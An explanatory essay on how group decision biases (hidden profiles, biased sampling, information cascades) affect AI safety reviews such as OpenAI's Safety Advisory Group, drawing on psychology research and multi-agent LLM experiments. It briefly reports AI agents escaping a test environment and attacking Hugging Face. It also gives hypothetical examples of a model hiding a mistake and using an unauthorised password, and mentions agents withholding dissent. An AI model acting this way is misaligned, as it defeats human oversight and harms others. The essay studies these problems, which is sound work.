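# Group decision biases in AI safety review and methods for eliciting independent judgements

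## How AI safety reviews reach a decision

In a safety review, a group judges the risk of an AI system and recommends or decides whether its developer may continue training it, use it inside the company, or release it to the public. The large AI companies hold these reviews before major releases. The reviewers rarely all have the same information. For example, one has the test scores, another has read a single alarming conversation with the model, and a third remembers an alert from the monitoring system that nobody could explain. The quality of the decision depends partly on whether the group combines this information.

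Groups often make poor use of what their members know. Members discuss what everyone already knew, follow whoever spoke first or ranks highest, and lose sight of unusual observations. These systematic errors are called group decision biases. One remedy is elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining each person's judgement, usually as a probability or a range, along with their reasons. Knowing how a company makes decisions helps show where these errors could enter and where a remedy could fit.

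### One model's route through OpenAI

OpenAI published its decision rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which deals with "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

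Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the upper threshold, in cybersecurity. OpenAI first judged that Astra might have reached it, then gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that, given suitable tools and access, the model could find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

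Under the framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on a model like Astra. Staff set a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches that score may have crossed a capability threshold. If doubt remains, the company can add "deep dives", which may be red-teaming (experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model), laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators.

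Someone then writes a summary called the Capabilities Report, which contains the automated test results and any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to read them. OpenAI does not say in the framework who compiles it. The compiler has more influence than the role suggests, because a round of testing can produce far more material than any committee will read, and the compiler decides what counts as noteworthy.

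The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. Test scores inform that judgment but do not determine it, so the finding depends a good deal on the group's discussion.

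A model that needs safeguards also has a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work, the remaining risk, and any notable limits of the information. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones. OpenAI says the SAG will try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

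OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) gives advice, but the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership and can review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision.

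How much a board committee can do with those powers depends on the information it receives. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that many directors work only part-time and rely on information from management. The same concern applies to OpenAI's committee, because under the framework it gets its reports from the leadership whose decisions it oversees. Employees can raise concerns about violations of the framework through a separate channel, and the company has committed to investigating those concerns.

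### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its threshold for harm is far lower, at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning invalid. The directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee the risk for EU purposes. The chain of decision from SAG to chief executive to board did not change, and for details of who decides on a release the company refers readers to the older document, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach.

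OpenAI's Preparedness team, whose work fed into that chain, assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI denied the report. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) then corrected the outlet's earlier story and reported only one change, that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its account.

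Whether OpenAI "dissolved" the team remains in dispute. Constantin reports that the working arrangement is undisputed, with senior staff in existing teams now responsible for separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's statement, the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

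Press reports give two reasons for the change. According to Engadget, OpenAI described it as part of "streamlining" before the company sells shares to the public. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said more capable technology needed more robust safeguards and that the restructuring would tie research, safety and security more closely to model development.

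Who holds the evidence matters more to a safety review than the label. Constantin thinks no single team has the whole picture any longer. If that is right, Jain or the SAG may now be the first to consider a worrying result in biology alongside one in cybersecurity, where previously one team might have compared them informally. Brockman's argument suggests the opposite, since specialists who work close to the developers may notice more. No public evidence shows which effect is larger.

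The rules may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, and that it would introduce safeguards earlier in development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) takes the same approach and arranges safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at release. A group that meets only before launch would be too late for most of these safeguards.

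### Other companies and outside audits

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, produces similar documents, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version of that policy, since rewritten, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and informed the board before going ahead. Anthropic also writes risk reports, and METR, an outside evaluation organisation, has reviewed some of them. Google DeepMind relies more on standing internal councils, a practice older than the current frameworks. Schuett and colleagues mention a DeepMind review committee that played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures.

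All three arrangements leave the decision inside the company. Outside audits are the main attempt to add an external check, and Illinois requires them under a state law, SB 315. In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised an external auditor and internal controls in a White House accord, which the Associated Press and other outlets described as voluntary.

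An auditor can examine the quality of the evidence or whether the company followed its own procedure, but neither task involves observing the advisory group as it reaches a decision. Schuett and colleagues also warn that when there are extra layers of review, other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they count on someone else to catch what they miss.

### Who holds which evidence

OpenAI says its risk assessments draw on many sources, including model evaluations, expert consultation, monitoring after release and incident investigations. It learns of possible incidents from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press. The table sorts the main kinds of evidence. Its middle column is inferred from those channels because OpenAI does not publish a list of who reads which evidence.

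| Evidence | Who probably sees it first | A route to the advisory group |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scores | The team that builds and runs the tests | The Capabilities Report |
| Red-team transcripts | The individual tester, who may work outside the company | A deep dive |
| Monitoring alerts | Staff who watch automated monitors and respond to incidents | An incident investigation |
| User data and complaints | Support staff and analysts | Monitoring after release |
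| Staff impressions | The employee who used the model | An escalation, or a remark in a report |

Red-teaming shows how evidence can be scattered among testers. In an account for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI said that more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o before launch. They spoke 45 languages between them and had access to different snapshots of the model over several months. A tester who noticed something odd in one language, in an early snapshot, might be the only person who ever saw it.

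Staff impressions are the hardest of these to pass up to decision-makers, because they aren't expressed as numbers. Before the release of a GPT-4o update in 2025, for example, some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

Research on groups distinguishes between shared and unshared information. Shared information is evidence that every member knew before the discussion, and unshared information is evidence that only one or some of them knew. If all the members of an advisory group have read the Capabilities Report, its contents are shared. If only one of them has also read a transcript in which the model concealed what it was doing, and the report omits that transcript, the transcript is unshared. The terms don't indicate how important the evidence is. The transcript may well be the most important evidence in the review, but the group can consider it only if the member who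 read it brings it up.

### What "independent" can mean

People who discuss safety reviews ask for independence all the time, and they mean at least three different things by it.

A judgement is independent, as the term is used here, if the reviewer records it before learning what the other reviewers think. Five OpenAI employees make independent judgements if each writes down a probability of serious misuse alone before the meeting, even though they all work for the developer and may have read the same report.

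Independence of evidence means that judgements rest on separately gathered information. Two teams that write and run their own tests have largely independent evidence, even if they talk every day and reach the same opinion. Keeping two reviewers apart does not make their evidence independent if they read the same summary, because both will miss anything it leaves out.

A reviewer's independence from the developer depends on who pays them, who appoints them and who can affect their career. An outside auditor is more independent than an employee, but perhaps not fully, since the company may be the client. Schuett and colleagues note that even a legally separate ethics board would have a contract with the company it reviews.

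A review can have one kind of independence without the others. For example, the SAG may ask outside experts for their opinion on evidence that staff have prepared for it. Those experts may have little obligation to OpenAI, but they are still assessing largely OpenAI's evidence. If they agreed with the SAG, that would be reassuring about the company's reasoning, but much less reassuring about what tests that nobody ran might have shown. A demand for "independent review" that does not specify the kind of independence can lead a company to commission the wrong kind of review.

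### Why companies use a group at all

One argument for having a group decide is that no one person understands virology, network security and the training of large models well enough to judge all of them, though a single well-informed official could decide faster. The group benefits from its members' range of knowledge only if they say what they know and the others take it in.

The other argument is statistical. Suppose each reviewer estimates a risk, and each estimate misses the truth by a random error with variance σ². If *n* reviewers make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then the average of their estimates has an error variance of

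σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

When reviewers' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance of their average falls to σ²/*n*, because one reviewer's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate. For example, if five reviewers are each typically off by 10 percentage points, their average is typically off by about 4.5 points.

If the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.5, which could easily happen if they read the same report and trained in the same field, the average of five reviewers is off by about 7.7 points. Twenty reviewers reduce that only to about 7.2, and adding more can't bring it below about 7.1. After the first few reviewers, a company gains more from people who err in different ways than from a larger committee.

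The formula also assumes that the errors centre on the truth, which is not always so in practice. If the tests underestimate what a model can do, every reviewer who trusts them will tend to underestimate it too, and averaging their judgements won't remove that error. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The calculation also applies to an average of separate estimates, and OpenAI does not describe the SAG as averaging its members' estimates. A group that talks until it agrees might be more accurate than such an average, because people can correct each other's mistakes, or less accurate, if talking makes their errors more alike.

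### What the published rules leave out

Schuett and colleagues list how a board makes decisions as one of five basic choices in designing it. OpenAI has published very little about how its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes decisions. The Preparedness Framework has the chair make "any final decisions needed for the SAG", which could mean breaking a tie or overruling every other member. OpenAI gives no voting rule or quorum in either framework, and does not say whether members record their views before they meet or who speaks first.

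It is also unclear how much of the underlying evidence the members review. Their task includes reviewing the reports "and all other relevant materials", which might include raw transcripts or, in practice, only an appendix. The company promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning internally, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. For major releases, it publishes the scope of testing, the evaluations and its reasons for the decision, with redactions where it considers them necessary. The company does not promise in either framework to record a dissenting opinion, pass it to the chief executive, or tell the public that a member objected.

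## Why groups discuss what everyone already knows

Discussion improves on the average of members' separate estimates when members share information the others don't have. Experiments since the 1980s suggest that they often fail to do this.

Suppose three reviewers are deciding whether to release a model. All three know of four reassuring results: the model refused harmful requests in a standard test, scored below the company's cybersecurity threshold, withstood an outside red team, and closely resembles an older model that caused no serious incidents. Each reviewer also knows of one warning sign that the others don't. One has read a transcript in which the model hid a mistake from its user. Another remembers a monitoring alert that nobody could explain. The third heard from a colleague that the model had used a password nobody gave it.

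A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Take the claim that the model is unsafe, and let every reviewer start at even odds. If each reassuring result has a ratio of 1/2 and each warning a ratio of 4, a reviewer who knows the four results and one warning arrives at odds of

1 × (1/2)⁴ × 4 = 1/4,

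which is a 20 percent probability that the model is unsafe. Someone who knew all three warnings would arrive at

1 × (1/2)⁴ × 4³ = 4,

or 80 percent. (Multiplying in this way assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, given that the model is safe or given that it isn't. Real test results seldom are, so the numbers only illustrate the point.)

Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. Each member's own information points to the wrong option, and only the combined information points to the right one. Averaging independent judgements does not help here, because all three reviewers would write down 20 percent. Their agreement might even look like confirmation. To get to 80 percent, they have to tell each other what they know.

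### The student election experiment

The research began with *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which asked groups of four university students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 items, such as grades, hobbies and views on dormitory rules. Candidate A had eight positive items, four neutral and four negative, while B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. A separate set of students had rated the items beforehand, so A was "best" only in having more of the qualities that students valued.

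In 18 groups, every member read everything. In the other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the information so that A looked worse than he was. In one version, each member read all four of A's negative items but only two of his eight positive ones, and all four of B's positive items but only one of his four negative ones. In another version, they divided the items so that half of the group would lean towards B and half towards C. In both versions, the four members together held every item, and the experimenters had told each member that the others might know things he or she didn't.

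| What members read | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Divided, most members leaning towards B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Divided, members split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Across the two versions that divided the information among members, 18 percent of 38 groups chose the best candidate, A, even though each group collectively had all the information it needed. Support for A fell slightly after discussion. Where most members had leaned towards B beforehand, his support grew from 61 to 75 percent.

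The groups behaved as if they were counting opinions. When three of the four members initially preferred the same candidate, 24 of 25 groups chose that candidate. Seven groups in which information was divided among the members did choose A, and in each of them at least two members happened to prefer A from the start.

Stasser and Titus also had the students write down everything they remembered about the candidates, before and after the discussion. Afterwards, members of the divided groups better recalled information in the eventual winner's favour, most of which they had read before they met. A good exchange would have taught them several new facts against the winner.

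### Why people leave out what only they know

Stasser and Titus explained these results with a biased sampling model. People rarely mention everything they know, so a discussion contains only a sample of the group's information, and items that many members know are more likely to come up.

A short calculation shows how large that advantage is. Suppose that each person who knows an item mentions it with probability *p*, whatever the others do. Each of them leaves it out with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* people know the item, all of them leave it out with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one person mentions it is

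1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose each member of a committee of six has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any item they know. An item that all six know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 percent of the time, while an item that only one member knows comes up 30 percent of the time. The shared item comes up more often because six people could mention it, even though nobody in this calculation prefers familiar facts or hides unfamiliar ones.

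With the same value of *p*, the three reviewers bring up each reassuring result in 66 percent of meetings and each warning in 30 percent. All three warnings come up together in fewer than 3 percent of meetings (0.3³). For that to happen in 90 percent of meetings, each reviewer would need to mention their own warning about 97 percent of the time.

Adding people to the committee widens the gap. With ten members, an item that everyone knows comes up 97 percent of the time, while an item that only one person knows still comes up 30 percent of the time. Experiments broadly agree. A summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a study of group decisions, reports that larger groups talk for longer and spend more of that time on shared information, without necessarily bringing up more unshared information or deciding better. The gap shrinks if members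 are more thorough or if a second reviewer knows the item. At *p* = 0.9, the unshared item comes up 90 percent of the time. At *p* = 0.3, a second reviewer who knows the item raises its chances from 30 to 51 percent.

The formula gives every item the same *p*, which probably understates the problem. Stasser and Titus argued that people more readily remember facts that support their current preference, and feel that others expect them to argue for their own side. A reviewer who favours release and thinks the unexplained alert is a glitch may therefore be much less likely to raise it than *p* implies.

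The formula also covers only the first mention of an item. After a member mentions a shared test score, five others can repeat it, whereas only one person can vouch for the warning. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* adds that people fail to allow for repetition. If three reviewers cite the same cybersecurity score, it may feel like three pieces of evidence.

### How a first opinion affects what people hear

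Sampling is only part of the problem, because people can still choose wrongly after seeing all the information. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested this without a live discussion in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*. Each participant first received part of the information about a hiring decision, then read a record of a discussion in which the members had exchanged all of it. Most participants whose first information had been misleading still failed to identify the best candidate.

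In a second experiment, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt traced this failure to preference-consistent evaluation, which means judging information more favourably when it supports the option one already prefers. Participants in the earlier experiments could still gain confidence in a fact by seeing someone else confirm it. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) tried to rule out this remaining group influence and concluded that people stick to a poor first preference even when nothing has gone wrong in the group.

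Scepticism about a surprising claim can be reasonable. A reviewer with strong evidence that a model is safe should need more than one odd transcript to change her mind. But she makes a mistake if she counts the same evidence twice. In the example of the three reviewers, each person's 20 percent already includes the four reassuring results. If a reviewer then discounts a colleague's warning because the model seems safe, she uses those four results a second time.

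This kind of double counting can keep reviewers from changing their minds even after they share everything they know. Suppose all three describe their warnings, but each discounts the other two warnings from a ratio of 4 to 1.5. Each reviewer's odds that the model is unsafe then rise from 1/4 to 1/4 × 1.5², or about 0.56. That is a probability of 36 percent, so all three still think the model is probably safe.

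The only person with a warning may also face the most sceptical audience. *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation* (Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt) found that people who knew they were in the majority showed a stronger bias when they evaluated unshared information, but not when they evaluated shared information. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 281 groups in which a language model facilitator got members to share more but did not significantly change the groups' decisions.

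Groups seem to decide better when their members start with different opinions. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a choice between four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the right candidate, and groups whose members disagreed at the start did better. Stasser and Titus had expected the same improvement in their groups split between B and C but did not find it. They had only 18 such groups, one of which never reached a decision, so the later experiment probably deserves more weight.

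### The reward for saying what others can confirm

People also have a social reason to stay with familiar facts. If a reviewer says that the model scored below the cybersecurity threshold, colleagues who have read the same report will nod. But if she says that the model seemed evasive on Tuesday, nobody can back her up, and someone may ask whether she can reproduce it. Group members think better of each other when they discuss what they all know, an effect that the psychologists Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman called "mutual enhancement" in 1999.

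An observer at a safety review would struggle to tell this cause from the other two. If nobody mentions an alert, the person who knew about it may have forgotten it, judged it unimportant because she already favoured release, or worried about looking foolish. The remedy depends on the cause. A longer agenda would help someone who forgot, but would do little for someone who expects her colleagues to dismiss what she says.

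### How large the effect is

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. The size of that effect depends on whether "eight times" refers to probabilities or to odds. If fully informed groups succeeded 80 percent of the time, groups with divided information would succeed 10 percent of the time under the first reading and 33 percent under the second, and either would be a serious loss for a safety review.

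According to *Consilience* (2026), a paper on reasoning by groups of AI agents, the meta-analysis also found that groups discussed substantially more shared than unshared information. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, suggest that discussing shared information does not itself make decisions worse. They asked three-person groups which of two professors had received a nomination for a teaching award. Half of the information was shared, and the experimenters divided the rest evenly among the members. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

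If the same holds for safety reviews, a committee can spend an hour on the published test scores without much harm, as long as the transcript, the alert and the password also come up. A chair could then monitor the discussion better by counting how many new facts members raise than by timing how long they spend on familiar ones.

Outside hidden profiles, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better under every condition it compared. Sharing may not cause all of this difference, since capable and friendly teams could be better both at sharing and at their work.

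### Would this happen in a real safety review?

Critics can fairly object that experimenters build these tasks to mislead. Stasser and Titus illustrated how much depends on how the information is divided. Suppose seven facts favour option A and four favour option B, spread over three people. If each person knows three facts for A and two for B, they all prefer A from the start, and the group chooses correctly even if nobody shares anything. If each person knows three facts for A and all four for B, they all start out preferring B. Hidden-profile experiments use the second kind of division, so they measure how groups cope with a hidden profile, not how often one occurs.

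Nobody appears to have published a count of hidden profiles in AI safety reviews. There is some reason to expect them, because developers usually fix the failures everyone has seen before they propose a release, and the remaining warnings may be known to few people. But some warnings are alarming enough that a reviewer would oppose the release without hearing her colleagues' evidence. If she has seen a model give working instructions for a nerve agent, for example, her group has at least one advocate for the right option. Sampling can still make her colleagues slow to learn of a less dramatic observation, whether or not the situation is a full hidden profile.

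Another doubt is that the participants were often students with little at stake. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports an experiment that gave all group members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions. The groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. Professional training does not seem to remove the bias either. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) found that teams of physicians also brought up shared information more readily than unshared information.

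The kind of question also matters. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave students a murder mystery. They told some groups that they had enough evidence to solve it, and others that they did not and would have to make a judgement. Groups that believed there was a definite answer were less likely to overlook unshared clues. This is a concern for committees such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes what the company calls a "holistic judgment". Nobody can check at the meeting whether a model is safe enough to release, and without a proof to look for, members may settle for agreement.

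A stronger objection is that members of a real committee know each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, compared three-person groups of strangers with groups in which two or all three members already knew each other. Strangers did best at identifying the guilty suspect when everyone had the same clues, but the groups with acquaintances did better when each member held unique clues. Strangers tended to combine their opinions, while groups of acquaintances pooled their information. A standing advisory group may therefore do better than the classic experiments suggest, but a panel of outside experts who first meet on the day of the review may not. Even members who know each other may not know what the others have seen that week.

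The hardest objection is that people may leave information out on purpose. Wittenbaum and colleagues argued in 2004 that group members choose what to disclose to serve their own goals, such as protecting a reputation or competing with a colleague. A later review, *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, likewise questions whether members of these groups cooperate. In an AI company, a manager may want her team's model to launch on schedule, and an employee who owns shares may gain if it does.

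The experiment with shared preferences and payments suggests that groups fail even when nobody has a reason to hold back, though deliberate withholding may add to the failure. Unshared evidence is far easier to suppress, because the only person who has read a transcript can keep it out of the discussion alone, while suppressing a shared test result would require every member to stay quiet. Reminders to share would do little to stop someone who has decided to withhold evidence.

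### Groups of AI agents

AI developers now divide many tasks among several AI agents, and a company could use such a group to sort through test results or investigate an incident. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tests whether language models pool information better than people do. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 hidden-profile tasks. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from human experiments, and generated the other 57 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

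In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a village. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. Each of these facts is of little use alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

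Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. A single agent with complete information chose correctly 80.7 percent of the time on average. When the researchers divided the same information among several agents and let them talk, accuracy was 30.1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best after discussion, at 67.1 percent, compared with about 98 percent with complete information. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower after discussion than with complete information.

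On three of the tasks, the researchers also tested people, in 24 online groups of four:

| Who decided | Divided information, before discussion | Divided information, after discussion | Complete information |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The agents reasoned better than the people when they had all the facts, and worse when they had to get the facts from each other. Three tasks are too few for a firm ranking. GPT-4.1 may also be at a disadvantage on the full benchmark, because the researchers kept only the generated tasks on which GPT-4.1 agents usually failed with partial information.

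The newest models in the test, GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 family, date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the average of 30.1 percent is a poor guide to how the best current agents would score. But a company cannot assume that stronger models are free of the problem. In this test, the GPT-5 models reasoned better alone than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini but did not do substantially better in groups.

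Longer discussions and larger groups helped little. GPT-4.1 agents did best after 15 rounds and worse after 20. Discussion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups worked on different tasks. Assigning one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 percent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 percent.

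Agents can also hide their doubts from the group. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) separates what agents believe from what they tell the others by asking each agent for two answers per round, one private and one shared with the group. It reports that discussion helps less when agents keep their disagreement private.

Li and colleagues tested whether the agents failed at sharing facts or at using them. On 18 tasks, they made every agent disclose everything it knew in the first round. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. A milder procedure raised accuracy to 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and 72.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

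These agents used the facts well once they had them, unlike the people who read a complete record of a discussion and kept their first preference. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A flooded bridge rules out a route, but a hiring decision, like most safety reviews, requires weighing strengths against weaknesses, which makes it easier to explain away an unwelcome fact.

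## How early opinions and seniority shape later ones

A reviewer usually hears her colleagues' conclusions even when she never hears their evidence. If two people she respects have just said that a model is safe to release, she has some reason to doubt her own worries, because they may know something she doesn't. Agreeing with them may be sensible for her, but it is bad for the group because the next reviewer learns nothing from her vote about what she saw.

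When people decide one after another, they can reach a point where each person does best to copy the earlier decisions, whatever their own evidence suggests. Economists call this an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, give the example of an academic paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who hears about the rejections becomes more likely to reject it too, even though the first two referees may have misjudged it by chance.

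### A cascade step by step

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and reviewers vote aloud in turn on which it is. Each has studied a different part of the evidence and formed a private opinion that is right 70 percent of the time. Each hears the earlier votes but not the reasons for them. A reviewer who finds the two sides exactly balanced votes for her own opinion.

Now suppose that the model is unsafe, but the first two reviewers happen to have seen reassuring evidence.

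1. The first reviewer has only her own evidence, so she votes "safe".
2. The second reviewer's evidence agrees with her vote, so he votes "safe" too. If his evidence had pointed to danger, the two opinions would have cancelled out and he would have voted "unsafe". Everyone can therefore tell from his vote what he saw.
3. The third reviewer has seen a warning sign. She infers that two colleagues saw reassuring evidence, and each of those opinions has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The odds that the model is safe are (7/3)² × 3/7 = 7/3, a probability of 70 percent, so she votes "safe" despite the warning.
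4. The fourth reviewer knows that the third would have voted "safe" whatever she had seen. He learns nothing from her vote, which leaves him in the position she was in, and he votes "safe" as well. So does everyone after him.

The first two reviewers are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. The rest of the time they disagree, their votes cancel, and the third reviewer starts afresh as if she were the first. A cascade begins as soon as one of these pairs agrees, so the probability that a long sequence settles on the wrong answer is

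0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.155.

| How the group decides | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 30% |
| Majority of three secret votes | 21.6% |
| Majority of five secret votes | 16.3% |
| Open votes in sequence, however many | 15.5% |
| Majority of nine secret votes | 9.9% |

A thousand people voting aloud are barely more reliable than five voting in secret. Bikhchandani and colleagues used a slightly different rule, under which anyone who finds the evidence balanced tosses a coin. This makes the second vote less informative and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 24.7 percent.

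An outsider can also badly misread a unanimous vote. Suppose a chief executive hears that all nine reviewers voted "safe". If she treats these as nine independent judgements, she will put the odds that the system is safe at (7/3)⁹, or about 2,000 to 1. But if the reviewers voted aloud in turn, only the first two votes carried any information, and the odds are about 5.4 to 1.

### What the calculation leaves out

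Real reviewers can explain their votes. If the third reviewer describes the warning sign as she votes, the fourth can weigh it, and a wrong answer need not persist. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people see all the earlier evidence as well as the decisions. In that second model, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes people's behaviour.

Yes-or-no votes also contribute to the problem. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by the economist In Ho Lee that people generally converge on the right action when they can choose from a continuous range. A reviewer who says "60 percent" reveals some of the doubts that a vote of "safe" would hide. In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) accept that watching others can combine information efficiently as well as block learning altogether.

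The model also assumes that reviewers have independent evidence and equal skill, reason perfectly, and gain nothing from agreeing. Perfect reasoning makes a cascade easy to break. Even after a hundred votes, everyone knows that the sequence rests on two opinions, so one new public test result as strong as a single reviewer's evidence is enough to make the next person use her own judgement again. Real people may count all hundred votes as evidence and dismiss the new result.

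The first voter has more influence when she is more accurate than the others. If a senior reviewer votes first and is right 75 percent of the time, while everyone else is right 70 percent of the time, each later reviewer should follow her even when his own evidence disagrees. The whole committee is then wrong whenever she is, which is 25 percent of the time. If she were slightly less accurate than the others, the second reviewer would use his own evidence and later reviewers would be better off. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that groups may do better if the best-informed people decide last, but see no obvious reason why a group would adopt that order on its own. They also concede that it is often unrealistic for the first person to determine every later decision, and that a large influence is more plausible.

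Earlier opinions can influence later ones between levels of an organisation as well as within a meeting. At OpenAI, the chief executive knows what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, and the board committee knows what both concluded. If the chief executive and the committee rely on those earlier conclusions instead of examining the evidence, three approvals may provide little more information than one.

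### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on difficult applications for new medicines. Members used to vote aloud in seating order. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member the chairman called on replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." In August 2007 the FDA switched to simultaneous electronic voting because it was worried that early votes would influence later ones. Members now explain their votes only after everyone has voted.

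In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from before and after a switch from sequential to simultaneous voting. Panels were unanimous 48 percent of the time when members voted in sequence and 29 percent of the time when they voted simultaneously.

Experts also agree when the evidence is clear, so agreement alone doesn't show that they followed each other. Newham and Midjord built a statistical model in which some members consider earlier votes and others rely only on their own assessment. The simultaneous votes helped them estimate how often members would agree without influence. They concluded that about half the members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9 percent of sequential votes were "herd votes", in which the member would have voted the other way if they had ignored the earlier votes.

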